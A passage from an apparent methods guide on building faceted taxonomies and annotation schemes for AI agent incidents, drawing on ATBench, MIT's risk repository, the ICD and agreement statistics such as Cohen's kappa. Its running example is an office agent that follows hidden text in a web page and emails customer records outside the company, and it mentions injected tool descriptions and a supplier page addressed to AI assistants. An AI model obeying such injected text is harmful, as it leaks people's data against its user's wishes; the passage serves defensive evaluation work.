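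They are less suitable for individual incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines an intentional risk as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. The person who wrote the hidden text expected the office agent's leak, but nobody at the company did. An annotator who chooses "human" as the cause will therefore choose "intentional", and one who chooses "AI" will probably choose "unintentional". Annotators need to know whose intent they are recording, so an evaluation team could have them record an intent for each actor. The team could also drop timing if it studies only agents already in use, because every incident would be "after deployment" and the facet would fail the test of differentiation.

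The repository's other classification sorts risks into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. The malicious actors domain covers people's intentional misuse of AI, so it repeats two answers from the causal facets, "human" and "intentional". It also separates similar harms. A false news story that a chatbot produces by accident belongs under misinformation, but the same story from a propaganda office belongs under malicious actors, so a researcher who counts only the misinformation domain would miss it.

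Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems*, object that the list mixes causes with effects. The socioeconomic domain does include both causes, such as competition between developers and weak regulation, and effects, such as inequality and environmental damage. If competition leads a company to release an unsafe model that harms the environment, two of these subdomains apply, one to the cause and the other to its effect.

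The domains are easier to defend as a way to browse a library of published risks, because many authors write about "malicious use" as a topic and policymakers will find it where they expect. A team labelling test results would do better to file deliberate misuse under the harm it causes. It can still produce a "malicious actors" total by selecting items with a human cause and deliberate intent.

### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

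The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, divides risk sources differently. The final text, from July 2025, groups them into a model's capabilities (what it can do), its propensities (what it tends to do), and its affordances and other sources. Affordances are what the model's surroundings let it do, such as use tools. The Code lists the risks themselves separately and specifies four that developers of the most advanced models must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

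A builder should treat the three groups as three facets rather than as categories of a single facet. The office agent could search a database and send email, it tended to follow instructions in whatever it read, and the company had given it access to both tools. The leak needed all three, so an evaluator who had to choose one would leave out most of the explanation. The Code sensibly lists deception under both capabilities and propensities, because a model may be able to deceive people but rarely do so, and evaluators need different tests for the ability and the tendency.

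The third group includes tool access, the number of users, the security of the developer's infrastructure and the balance between attackers and defenders. These don't answer a common question, so the group fails the test of homogeneity. But it has a place for the manager's decision to open the whole customer database to the agent, which ATBench's three facets leave out. They differ partly because the Code classifies a model and its setting before anything has gone wrong, while ATBench classifies a completed run. A company could reasonably take ATBench's facets and add one for access.

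The MIT group moved from a list to facets when it rebuilt its taxonomy of safety measures. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) had sorted 831 measures into four categories: governance and oversight, technical and security, operational process, and transparency and accountability. A rule that an employee must approve an AI agent's emails could go under governance and oversight, since it sets up human oversight, or under operational process, since it governs how people use the system.

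The newer scheme has one facet for what a measure aims to achieve and another for how it brings about change. The MIT AI Risk Initiative calls these the "domain" and the "instrument". The approval rule and a software lock on outgoing email have the same aim but use different instruments, so a manager who finds that employees approve everything without reading it can look for another measure with the same aim. The actor, the stage of the system's life and the risk remain separate facets.

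### Logical and statistical independence

"Orthogonal" can mean logically independent or statistically independent. Two facets are logically independent if no category in one by definition requires or rules out a category in the other. They are statistically independent if knowing an item's category in one facet doesn't help predict its category in the other. In symbols, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) for every category A in the first facet and B in the second.

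Hidden text could make an agent leak records or pay a false invoice, so its definition says nothing about the harm. In practice, attackers might use it mostly to steal records. Imagine 100 incidents:

| | Privacy harm | Financial harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a web page | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Malicious instruction from a user | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Cramér's V measures the strength of such an association, from 0 for none to 1 for the strongest possible. For a table with r rows, c columns and n items,

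V = √(χ² / (n × min(r − 1, c − 1))).

The χ² (chi-squared) statistic compares the observed counts with the counts expected under independence. Here, the expected count in each cell is 50 × 50 / 100 = 25 incidents. Every observed count differs from that by 15, so each cell contributes 15² / 25 = 9, and the four cells give χ² = 36. V is √(36 / 100) = 0.6, which is a strong association.

The company should still keep both facets. If it recorded only the source and guessed the harm, it would be wrong about 20 of the 100 incidents. Ten of these are financial losses from hidden text, and the finance department would never learn of them from a report that treated hidden text as a privacy problem. The pattern could also change as soon as attackers found false invoices more profitable. The association between source and harm is also useful to know, and the company needed both facets to find it.

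A high V is a reason to reread the definitions. Two correlated facets are both informative if the correlation comes from how attackers behave. But if one definition contains the other, as with unauthorised disclosure and privacy harm, the second label adds little information, and the builder should redraw the boundary between them or derive one label from the other.

In a benchmark such as ATBench, any association among the labels partly reflects how the designers sampled the categories. Cramér's V also tends to be too high when a table has many cells and few items. ATBench's 497 unsafe trajectories are divided among 8 sources and 14 failure modes. Even if the two facets were unrelated, χ² would average about 7 × 13 = 91, which corresponds to a V of roughly √(91 / (497 × 7)) = 0.16.

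### Hjørland's objection

All the criteria so far concern whether a set of facets is clear and consistent. Hjørland argues that this is not enough. He describes facet analysis as a rationalist method, one that relies more on reasoning about concepts in advance than on evidence about the things being classified.

He supports this with the history of chemistry. The formula H₂O looks like a faceted description, since it combines a few basic parts by rule. But chemists had to discover that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen, and they could not have learned this by analysing the word "water". A scheme based on earth, air, fire and water could have been consistent and still have had the wrong elements. Hjørland also cites John Stuart Mill on Linnaeus, who grouped plants by their numbers of stamens and pistils. Anyone can count these, so the groups are clear, but Mill complained that there was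 little else to say about the plants in each group. Mill thought the groups in a good scientific classification should support many important generalisations.

ATBench is open to this criticism. Its designers chose the three facets by reasoning, and software generated the trajectories to fit them, so the trajectories can't show that these are the right facets for real failures. Li and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 2,000 more trajectories from the same software, and its accuracy on R-Judge, a benchmark of real agent records, rose from 81.0% to 87.6%. This suggests that the synthetic trajectories resemble real ones. But the R-Judge test covered only verdicts of safe or unsafe, so the result doesn't show that these three facets are a better way to divide failures than others.

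*When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) makes a similar complaint about MIT's first taxonomy of safety measures, which the MIT group derived entirely from published frameworks. After analysing how organisations responded to real AI incidents, the paper adds four categories and nine subcategories. These responses evidently included measures that the frameworks had missed, but the additions extend the list without replacing the question it is based on.

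Hjørland accepts that arranging terms in logical categories makes it easier to notice what is missing, but he argues that builders also need empirical, historical and practical methods. Some members of the facet tradition would have partly agreed. Vickery, for example, wanted builders to start by examining the literature on a subject, though Hjørland replies that Vickery never explained how to get from the literature to the categories.

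Mill's standard suggests a test for AI facets. A builder could take incidents that weren't used to design the scheme and check whether those with the same risk source respond to the same defence. If filtering web pages prevents most of the failures labelled "indirect prompt injection" and few of the others, the category supports a generalisation that engineers can use. If the same defence works equally well across all the sources, the facet may not be worth the labelling time, even if it is logically sound.

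### When a short flat list is enough

The main practical objection to facets is that they make labelling slower. Each extra facet gives reviewers more definitions to learn and another label to check. A team that has to review 10,000 conversations in a week may reasonably prefer one list of eight categories to three lists with a total of 32.

Automatic labelling doesn't yet remove the need for manual work. When Li and colleagues tested models in early 2026, GPT-5.4 correctly labelled the failure mode for only 13.5% of unsafe trajectories and the harm for 30.2%. A small AgentDoG model, trained for this task, did better but reached only 16.5% on failure mode. Newer models may improve on these figures, but a company should check a sample by hand before it fills three columns with a model's labels.

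The instructions for Qwen3Guard, a model that filters conversations, are a compromise between a flat list and full faceted classification. They list eight kinds of unsafe content, including violence, personal information and copyright violation, but keep two questions separate: whether the content is safe, unsafe or controversial, and whether the assistant refused the request. If the developers had put "refusal" in the list beside "violence", the filter would have had trouble classifying an assistant's refusal of a violent request. In effect, they built three small facets, only one of which has more than three categories.

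Denton recommends simpler structures wherever they work, with a hierarchy for one question, a grid for two, and facets for three or more. A short flat list is fine for a single decision if all its entries answer the same question. The company could begin with a list of five harms. If it keeps the full trajectories, it can add a column for risk source when an engineer asks how many of the leaks began with a web page, though someone will have to reread the old cases. If the list had mixed harms and sources, the company would have to relabel every case before it could count either one.

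## Writing the categories within each facet

Even a facet with a clear question needs a list of answers, written so that two people who read the same trajectory choose the same one. A short name such as "privacy" or "tool misuse" is rarely enough to produce that agreement.

### What an entry should contain

The International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization (WHO) maintains to count causes of death and illness, is a good model. *ICD-11* (Harrison, Weber and colleagues, 2021) reports that at least 120 countries use the tenth edition. Coders who will never meet therefore have to apply the same categories in the same way.

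WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide* explains the inclusions and exclusions that accompany an entry's title and description. Inclusions are examples of diagnoses that belong in the category. Some are common, and others are borderline cases that show the boundary between categories. Exclusions are conditions that a coder might expect to find in the category but that belong elsewhere. For example, the entry for an overactive pituitary gland excludes Cushing syndrome.

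An entry for the office agent's risk source could follow the same pattern.

| Part | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|
| Definition | Text in outside content, such as a web page, document or email, that directs an AI system to do something the user did not request |
| Includes | Hidden text in a web page; an instruction in an invoice or screenshot; an instruction that the agent notices and ignores |
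| Excludes | Instructions in the user's own message (see direct prompt injection); instructions in a tool's description (see tool description injection); false statements with no instruction (see unreliable information) |
| Borderline | A supplier's page openly asks AI assistants to send the supplier an email once they have read the terms, and the agent does so. Include it, because the employee did not ask for an email |

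Li and colleagues define this category in ATBench by malicious instructions, so their annotators may have to judge the motive of whoever wrote the instructions. The supplier in the borderline example may only have wanted a receipt. It is easier to judge whether the employee requested the action, because the annotator can check the trajectory. But this test widens the category to include thoughtless web design as well as attacks, and a team that studies attackers would want a narrower one.

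Category names need care too. Cimino's *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century* (1998) sets out requirements for medical terms, and SNOMED International's *Medical Vocabularies*, a 2026 guide to a large clinical terminology, still addresses them one by one. Cimino wants every term to have exactly one meaning and every meaning to have only one term. "MI" fails because it could stand for myocardial infarction, mitral insufficiency or medical informatics. "Leak" has the same fault in AI work, where it can mean a leak of customer records, a model's weights or its confidential instructions.

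### How fine the categories should be

Different users want different amounts of detail. In Cimino's example, a general practitioner might object to choosing between fine subtypes of diabetes, while a specialist would insist on them. A taxonomy builder can serve both kinds of user with two levels of category, such as "tool failure" above "incorrect tool parameters".

The number of cases limits how much detail is worth having. If an evaluator measures a rate from n independent cases, the margin of error at 95% confidence is at most about 1/√n, and it is largest for rates near a half. The maximum is about 20 percentage points for 25 cases, 10 points for 100 and 5 points for 400. ATBench has about 35 unsafe trajectories for each of its 14 failure modes, so a model's accuracy on an average failure mode is uncertain by up to 17 points. A company with 60 failures on file would have only about four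 per category if it copied those 14 failure modes, so it would learn more from four broad categories.

*Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) uses a much more detailed taxonomy. Opir is a family of small, fast models that check prompts and responses for unsafe content. Its taxonomy has 996 labels, with 16 top-level categories, 126 below them and 854 at the bottom. To build the training data, Stepanov and Smechov had a language model write 30 unsafe prompts for each label, or nearly 30,000 before later additions.

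This much detail forces variety into the training data and lets an engineer pick out specific problems. For example, Opir divides indirect prompt injection by where the injected text appears, with separate labels for web pages, documents, emails, calendars, images and code repositories. That distinction would help the engineer who filters web pages for the office agent.

But many of the most specific labels are hard to tell apart. The eight kinds of psychological abuse include emotional blackmail, coercive control, and manipulative guilt or fear. "Leave me and I'll tell everyone what you did" could be any of these, and it also fits "blackmail threats" in another branch. Stepanov and Smechov let a text have several labels, so the filter still works despite the overlap, but the labels are a poor basis for counting.

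Checking whether such labels work also takes a lot of work. Stepanov and Smechov tested their models on 17 test datasets, using the categories that came with each, and the best model averaged 54% accuracy. They report no accuracy for their own 854 most specific labels. Measuring it to within 10 points for each label would take about 85,000 label assignments checked by a person.

Some of this detail would need fewer labels in a separate facet. A "channel" facet with the categories web page, document, email, calendar, image and repository would describe both false information and injections, without a new set of labels for each. For the remaining detail, a builder can keep a fine category if somebody would act differently because of it and it is likely to collect at least about 25 cases. Rare but catastrophic failures are exempt from that minimum, since the team will want to examine every one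 rather than estimate a rate.

### The case for mutually exclusive categories

The most obvious benefit of exclusive categories within a facet is that each item counts once. If the company recorded privacy, financial and reputational harm for the office agent's email, that email would add three to the total, and a careless reader could mistake it for three incidents.

Exclusive categories also make it easier to assign responsibility. "Indirect prompt injection" can belong to the engineer who filters web pages. If the same incident were also labeled "corrupted tool feedback", the team that maintains the browser would share responsibility, and each could wait for the other to act. This reason is weaker in the failure-mode facet. The office agent would not have leaked the records if the email tool had refused to send them outside the company, or if the agent had asked the employee first. Two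 teams have something to fix, and with a single label, only one would know to act. The company could instead name an owner for each incident in a separate column.

The third benefit is stable statistics. Harrison and colleagues describe mutual exclusivity as a property of statistical classifications such as the ICD, in which each concept has only one place. Stroke could fit in two, because it involves the circulatory system and damages the nervous system. The ICD's tenth edition had it in the cardiovascular chapter, and the eleventh has it under neurology. Countries can compare their totals with either placement, as long as they all use the same one. If the company's annotators instead choose freely between "tool misuse" and "unconfirmed action", a change of staff could look like a change in the agent's behaviour.

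The ICD's categories exclude one another for a single diagnosis, but a patient can have several diagnoses, each with its own code. A hospital can record both a diabetic coma and the type 2 diabetes behind it. A builder of an AI taxonomy can do the same by classifying each harm separately in the harm facet, rather than the incident as a whole. The privacy loss and the financial loss from the same email then get separate labels.

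### Blurred edges and multiple harms

Philosophers and psychologists have long doubted that ordinary categories have sharp boundaries. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that no single feature is common to all games. Card games, ball games and children's games resemble one another as family members do, with different games sharing different features. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people regard some members of a category as better examples than others. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin. On this view, if categories have both typical and doubtful members, a rule that every item must be clearly inside or outside a category misdescribes them.

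The same dispute exists in medicine. Cimino reports Marsden Blois's argument that a high-level concept such as a heart attack has no necessary attributes, only ones that are often present, like chest pain. Cimino replies that a heart attack can still be defined as a particular disease process in a particular part of the body.

"Tool misuse in a specific context" has unclear boundaries of this kind. Emailing customer records to a stranger is a typical case. Emailing them to a marketing contractor who is entitled to see half of them is less typical, and reviewers might reasonably disagree about it. But a partition only needs a rule that gives one answer for each item, and the rule can be somewhat arbitrary. For example, "under 18" and "18 or over" are mutually exclusive, even though people change little on the day they turn 18. For tool misuse, the builder could rule that sending any record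 to someone not entitled to it counts as misuse.

So blurred edges make exclusive categories harder to write, but not impossible. Rosch's work also suggests giving annotators a typical example along with the definition and the borderline case.

A more serious objection is that one incident can cause multiple harms. Suppose criminals use the leaked customer list to defraud some customers, and the company then loses a large contract. The losses of privacy and money are both clear cases, and no rewording will turn them into one harm. Cimino describes a similar problem with hepatorenal syndrome, which is kidney failure in people with severe liver disease. A vocabulary with categories for liver disease and kidney disease has to place it under both.

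If annotators think an incident is either A or B but can't tell which, the boundary between the two categories is unclear. If they think it is both, the boundary may be fine and the incident needs two labels.

### Redrawing the boundary, adding labels or choosing one

When annotators are torn between two categories, the builder can redraw the boundary, let them record both, or give them a rule for choosing a primary label.

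When a case could go in either of two categories, the best remedy is to redraw the categories. Sometimes adding a sentence to the exclusions is enough. At other times the two categories describe different aspects of a case, as "tool misuse" and "unconfirmed or over-privileged action" partly do, since an agent can misuse a tool with or without permission. If the company makes permission a separate yes-or-no facet, annotators can record both that the office agent misused the email tool and that nobody had approved the message.

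A builder could also try to make the categories mutually exclusive again by adding combined ones, such as "privacy and financial harm". This works for a few common pairs, but covering every combination of ten kinds of harm would take 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 categories, including the ten single harms. Few annotators would search such a list carefully.

Allowing several labels is the natural remedy for a "both". The arithmetic in Opir shows how the two kinds of labelling differ. The model first gives each label i a raw score aᵢ. If it has to choose one label, it converts the scores with the softmax function,

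pᵢ = e^(aᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(aⱼ),

which makes the labels compete for a total probability of 1, and keeps the highest. If it may choose several, it converts each score separately with the sigmoid function,

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−aᵢ)),

and keeps every label that reaches a threshold, which is 0.5 by default.

If a model scores the leak at 2 for privacy, 0.5 for financial harm and −1 for reputational harm, softmax gives 78.6%, 17.5% and 3.9%, so the model reports only privacy. The sigmoid gives 88%, 62% and 27%, so the model reports financial harm as well. The scores are the same in both cases, and the model omits financial harm in the first only because it has to choose one label.

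*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. The researchers collected news reports of AI failures, grouped them into 54,386 incidents and labelled each with categories based on MIT's taxonomy. An incident can have several domain labels but only one causal label, which combines MIT's three causal facets.

For the office agent, the domain labels could include both the loss of privacy and the attack on the system's security. The causal label fits worse because it can record either the attacker's intent or the agent's mistake, but not both. If the annotator chose the agent's mistake, a count of deliberate attacks by humans would miss the leak.

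The domain labels don't show which domain is the main one, so a reader can't tell whether an incident was mostly about privacy or only touched on it. The totals are also harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues give "lack of capability or robustness" a proportion of 19.78%, but don't say whether this is a share of incidents or of labels.

It is also easy to underestimate how many mistakes a model makes. In a test, the model that labelled all the incidents got 93.4% of its yes-or-no decisions about subdomains right. Many of these decisions were easy, because most subdomains clearly don't apply to most incidents. With 25 decisions for each incident, the model still made an average of 1.6 mistakes per incident.

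ATBench uses a primary label in every facet. Annotators work in causal order, labelling the earliest source, then the dominant unsafe behaviour, then the principal consequence, which may have happened or been clearly intended. When in doubt, they choose the label most central to the chain of events. Li and colleagues adopted the primary-label rule to keep results for each category stable and to stop annotators from tagging every incidental problem.

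"Earliest" is a good tie-break because an annotator can read the trajectory from the top and stop at the first factor that qualifies. "Dominant" and "most central" need more judgement. Because an intended consequence counts, the office agent's leak would be labelled "privacy" even if the email had bounced. That is sensible for testing an agent, but a data-breach officer needs to know whether anyone received the records.

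The main drawback of assigning only one label is that it leaves out secondary categories. Li and colleagues acknowledge that one label may miss other valid interpretations when a failure has several causes. Under their rule, the office agent's failure mode is tool misuse. Managers deciding whether the agent may send email without approval would probably search for "unconfirmed or over-privileged action" and miss the case they were worried about.

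The rule can also make a model's answer look worse than it is. In one ATBench trajectory, the agent picked a malicious tool. All four models that judged the trajectory recognised the danger but chose broader failure modes, such as unconfirmed action. Some of those answers might have been acceptable as second labels.

The right tie-break depends on what the label is for. In the ICD, if a patient with type 2 diabetes dies in a diabetic coma and analysts can keep only one code, WHO prioritizes the diabetes, because prevention depends on the underlying cause. If a hospital admits the same patient, it keeps the code for the coma in its statistics, because the coma was the reason for the admission. For the email decision, the company should likewise put lack of approval ahead of other failure modes, unless it has already made approval a separate facet.

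A company that can handle the extra work should record every label that clearly applies and mark one as primary. It can then count items by primary label and search by any label. Annotators have to make more decisions, so it makes sense to allow multiple labels only in facets where somebody will use them.

### Residual categories

Exhaustiveness looks much easier to achieve than exclusivity, because adding an "other" category for whatever doesn't fit the named ones makes any list exhaustive. This keeps the totals complete but gives no information about what "other" contains.

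Cimino thinks medical vocabularies should not have categories such as "not elsewhere classified". Such a category can't have a definition of its own, because its meaning depends on every other category in the list. Whenever someone adds a category, the residual one shrinks but keeps its name. Anyone who compares old and new records may then mistake this change for a change in the world.

The same thing would happen with the office agent. Suppose the company starts with three risk sources: users, outside content and "other". In the first year, "other" has 12 incidents, including 8 in which a tool's description contained malicious instructions. The company then adds a category for malicious tools. If the same incidents happen in the second year, "other" falls from 12 to 4, and a manager who sees only that row could conclude that unexplained failures have become rarer.

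The ICD nonetheless keeps its residual categories. Harrison and colleagues explain that its main statistical list has to cover the whole field, which requires "other specified" and "unspecified" categories. A country's mortality figures have to include deaths from unusual causes.

The structure of the eleventh edition reduces the conflict with Cimino. WHO derives its statistical lists from the Foundation, a database of about 80,000 entries that has no residual categories. Those categories appear only in the derived lists, where they make the totals complete. An evaluation team can do the same by keeping the full trajectory with a plain description of what happened, and using "other" only in its tables. If it later adds a category, it can reread the old cases and move the ones that belong there.

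WHO also uses two kinds of catch-all category instead of a single "other". Coders use "unspecified" when the record lacks the information to choose a category, and "other" when the record is specific but the list has no category for it. They choose the "other" under the closest match, so the code still carries some information. In an AI taxonomy, coding an incident as "other tool failure" would at least send it to the people who maintain the tools.

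Without an "unspecified" category, people may fill the gap with an assumption. Older editions of the ICD classified an aortic aneurysm with no stated cause as syphilitic. An annotator who can't tell why an agent failed could easily blame the model in the same way, especially if the list includes "inherent agent or model failure" and nothing vaguer. The count of model failures would then include unexplained cases.

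Some residual categories are hard to spot. ATBench has no harm called "other", but part of its definition of "functional and opportunity harm" covers flawed conclusions that the other harm categories don't capture. Opir has a branch called "other or uncertain" with 12 bottom-level labels, which puts WHO's two situations under one heading. ATBench can manage without an explicit "other" because its software generates each trajectory from categories already on the list, whereas a company that labels real incidents may find some that fit none of its categories.

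Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star argue in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), a study of the ICD and other classifications, that residual categories hide the differences between the things inside them, and that what ends up there depends on what the designers thought worth naming. Suppose the company's list of harms has privacy, financial loss, damage to systems and "other". A customer's fear after a stalker obtains their address and an afternoon an employee wasted on a bad summary would both go into "other". The report might then show only "other, 6%", and readers wouldn't know that customers had been frightened.

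Naming more harms would help, but no list will stay complete. In its final report of 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI called a comprehensive list of AI risks for all time "a fool's errand" because the technology is changing so quickly, according to Silicon Republic's *UN AI body*. It preferred to start from vulnerable communities and ask who is at risk, where, and who should be accountable. Abercrombie and colleagues quote the same phrase but argue that a clear taxonomy of harms is still necessary, partly so that citizens and campaign groups can report violations.

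These positions are compatible, because a company only needs a list that covers its own agent until the next revision. The advisory body's question about who is at risk would also make a useful facet that is fairly easy to complete: customers, employees, the company itself and anyone else.

"Anyone else" is also a residual category, but it is less troublesome than "other risk source" because its meaning depends on the company's relationships with people, which change slowly, rather than on which attacks somebody has already thought of. Cimino's objection is therefore strongest for facets that list dangers and weaker for those that divide a known group of people or the parts of a system.

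### A rule for each facet

A builder should make categories mutually exclusive if annotators can apply a simple tie-break and someone needs totals that add up. Allowing several labels is better when an incident can clearly belong to more than one category and different people need to find it. These criteria lead to the following rules for the office agent.

| Facet | Labels for each incident | If two categories seem to fit | Residual categories |
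|---|---|---|---|
| Risk source | One | Choose the earliest in the trajectory | "Other" under users, outside content, tools and the agent itself; "other" for anything else; "unspecified" |
| Failure mode | One primary label, and others that clearly apply | Choose the one that matters most to the decision at hand | "Other action"; "other output"; "unspecified" |
| Harm | Every harm that clearly applies, with one marked as the main harm | Record both, and mark the more serious one | "Other", with a note of who suffered it; "unspecified" |
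| Employee approval | One: yes or no | Check whether the approval covered this particular action | "Unspecified" only |

The company should count "other" and "unspecified" separately for each facet, because they call for different fixes. If many incidents are "unspecified", the records lack detail and the company should log more of what the agent does. The list of categories is incomplete if many incidents are "other". Zhang and colleagues suggest that incidents in broad categories such as "other" may point to emerging risks and not just annotator mistakes.

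Every incident labeled "other" should come with a sentence describing it. Annotators should write this sentence before they look at the categories, since a list of options can influence what people notice. WHO similarly forbids software from prompting doctors and coders with lists, because lists narrow the range of diagnoses. Someone should regularly read all the descriptions and, if several describe the same thing, consider adding a category at the next revision.

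A small "other" category is weaker evidence than it seems that the list is complete. If none of n incidents needed "other", the true share p of incidents that need it could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, because the chance of seeing none, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls to 0.05 when p is roughly 3/n. For 100 incidents, that limit is about 3%. Tired annotators may also put odd cases into the nearest named category to avoid writing a description. The company can look for this by rereading a random sample from its largest categories and checking whether each incident fits the definition.

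## Trying the taxonomy out before using it

Definitions that look clear to the person who wrote them may not be clear to anyone else. Before the company labels all its incidents, it should ask several people to label the same small set independently and see where their labels differ. This pilot takes much less work than relabelling a year of incidents.

### Running a pilot

The company could start with 100 trajectories, 60 chosen at random and 40 because they look difficult. The random ones show how often annotators will agree in ordinary work. The difficult ones should include borderline cases, cases that seem to fit no category and a few examples of each rare category, which a random sample may miss. The company should calculate agreement separately for the two groups, because the difficult cases would lower the combined figure.

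At least three people should label every trajectory, using only the written definitions and without discussing the cases. One of them should not have helped write the taxonomy. It also helps if annotators record how sure they are. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes an incident taxonomy, *Goals, Methods, and Failures*, in which annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential". If two annotators disagree and both were unsure, the trajectory probably lacks the evidence to settle the question. If both were sure, they probably read the definitions differently.

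### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of cases that two annotators label the same way. Suppose annotators A and B both review the same 100 incidents and decide whether an employee had approved what the agent did in each. The numbers below come from an example in Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), a survey of agreement measures.

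| | A: approved | A: not approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: approved | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| B: not approved | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The annotators agree on 20 + 50 = 70 incidents, so raw agreement is 70%. But they would often agree even if they picked labels at random. A chooses "approved" for 30% of incidents and B for 40%, so by chance both would choose it for 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%. Both would choose "not approved" for 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, which brings the agreement expected by chance to 54%.

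Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining possible agreement that the annotators achieved. If Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Raw agreement isn't comparable across facets because chance agreement depends on the number of categories. Two people who pick at random, using every category equally often, will agree half the time in a facet with two categories but only about 7% of the time in a facet with 14. After correcting for chance at those rates, raw agreement of 70% gives a score of 0.40 for the two-category facet and 0.68 for the 14-category facet.

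A very common category also inflates raw agreement. If 95% of incidents are "not approved", two people who label at random in those proportions will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of incidents, so raw agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

Kappa doesn't make facets perfectly comparable either. *The clubfoot assessment protocol (CAP)*, a clinical study, notes that kappa tends to fall as the number of categories rises, and reports raw agreement alongside kappa. Kappa is also designed for cases with exactly one label each. The company allows several labels per case in the harm facet, so it can calculate a separate kappa for each harm as a yes-or-no question. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* offers a version of kappa for items with more than one label.

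Researchers disagree about how high kappa should be. The clubfoot study calls anything above 0.60 good. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised a related measure called alpha, wants more than 0.80 for firm conclusions and allows only tentative ones between 0.67 and 0.80.

Small samples make any threshold hard to apply. Even with 100 incidents, the kappa of 0.35 above has a 95% interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.54. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares experts' ranking of 17 risks with a ranking from incident data and reports a kappa of 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. That interval includes zero, so the two rankings may agree no better than chance.

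### Studying the confusions

The agreement figure shows which facet has a problem. To find the cause, the company should list the pairs of categories that annotators confuse most often and reread the cases where they confused them with the annotators.

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, classified 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children. Two annotators worked independently, and their agreement (alpha) on a random sample of 150 incidents was 0.73 for harm and 0.67 for failure mode. They had the most trouble separating violations of a setting's norms from breaches of governance rules, and improper use from malicious use. The researchers therefore treat all their findings about failure modes as provisional.

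The difference between improper and malicious use depends on motive, which a news report may not establish. A company with the same problem could define malicious use by something visible in the trajectory, such as a user stating a harmful aim. It could also merge the two categories into "misuse" if it would respond to both the same way. Merging categories nearly always raises raw agreement (a facet with one category would score 100%), so a higher score isn't enough reason to merge.

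If one annotator keeps disagreeing with the others, that person may have misunderstood a definition, but if the whole group splits, the definition needs rewriting. After any change, the annotators should label new cases, because they may remember what the group decided on the old ones.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of failures by AI coding assistants, followed most of this procedure. Two new annotators practised by labelling 100 reported issues together, then independently labelled fresh sets of 30 and 39. Their kappas against the lead author's labels were 0.93 and 1.00. The researchers later merged narrow categories, such as infinite loops and memory leaks, into broader ones.

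Scores that high may partly reflect unwritten rules that annotators picked up while practicing together. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) used a stricter test, giving an outside engineer only the definitions of six categories and descriptions of 20 incidents. The engineer matched the author's label every time, which the paper calls strong evidence that the taxonomy is unambiguous. But 20 incidents are too few to support that conclusion, because an annotator who agrees with the author 86% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of matching all 20.

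### ATBench's agreement study and audit

Li and colleagues had three graduate students with research experience in agent safety independently label 50 unsafe trajectories from ATBench, the benchmark with one primary label in each of three facets. The students received the full definitions and labelling rules. On average, they matched the benchmark's final labels 84.7% of the time for both risk source and harm, and 67.3% of the time for failure mode.

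The number of categories explains little of the gap, although failure mode has the most. If all categories were equally common, agreement corrected for chance would be 0.82 for source, 0.65 for failure mode and 0.83 for harm. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to failure modes with similar meanings, which seems right.

The study compares each student with the benchmark but not with the other students. If all three chose the same label and it differed from the benchmark's, the benchmark may be wrong. A pilot should therefore also compare annotators with one another.

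An annotator who has to get all three labels right will do worse than any of these figures suggests. If errors in the three facets are independent, the chance of matching all three is

0.847 × 0.673 × 0.847 ≈ 0.48.

Only about 48% of trajectories would get the same full set of labels as in the benchmark, assuming that an annotator who gets one facet wrong is no more likely than usual to get another wrong. Without that assumption, the figure could be anywhere from 37% to 67%. It is probably somewhat above 48%, since a confusing trajectory is likely to cause errors in more than one facet.

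The audit of the whole benchmark showed the same pattern, changing only 5 of 1,000 verdicts but 165 labels. The five reviewers were all from the research team. Two checked each trajectory, and a third settled disagreements. They corrected labels in 129 unsafe trajectories, with 64 corrections to the source, 67 to the failure mode and 34 to the harm. If the corrections had been independent across facets, they would have affected about 148 trajectories, so mistakes tended to occur together.

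About a quarter of the unsafe trajectories thus had at least one wrong label, even though a language model had already checked the labels for consistency. An evaluation team that generates its own test cases should expect to correct many labels by hand.

The reviewers changed about 13% of the failure-mode labels, but the students disagreed with 33% of the final ones. One likely reason is that the reviewers could see the existing label and had to decide whether the trajectory supported it. People often accept a plausible label they wouldn't have chosen themselves. A pilot that shows annotators a suggested label will therefore probably overstate how clear the categories are.

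### Labelling with a model

Models have done much worse than people on ATBench's labels.

| Labeller | Risk source | Failure mode | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three students, average (50 trajectories) | 84.7% | 67.3% | 84.7% |
| AgentDoG 1.5, 4B version | 75.2% | 27.5% | 62.9% |
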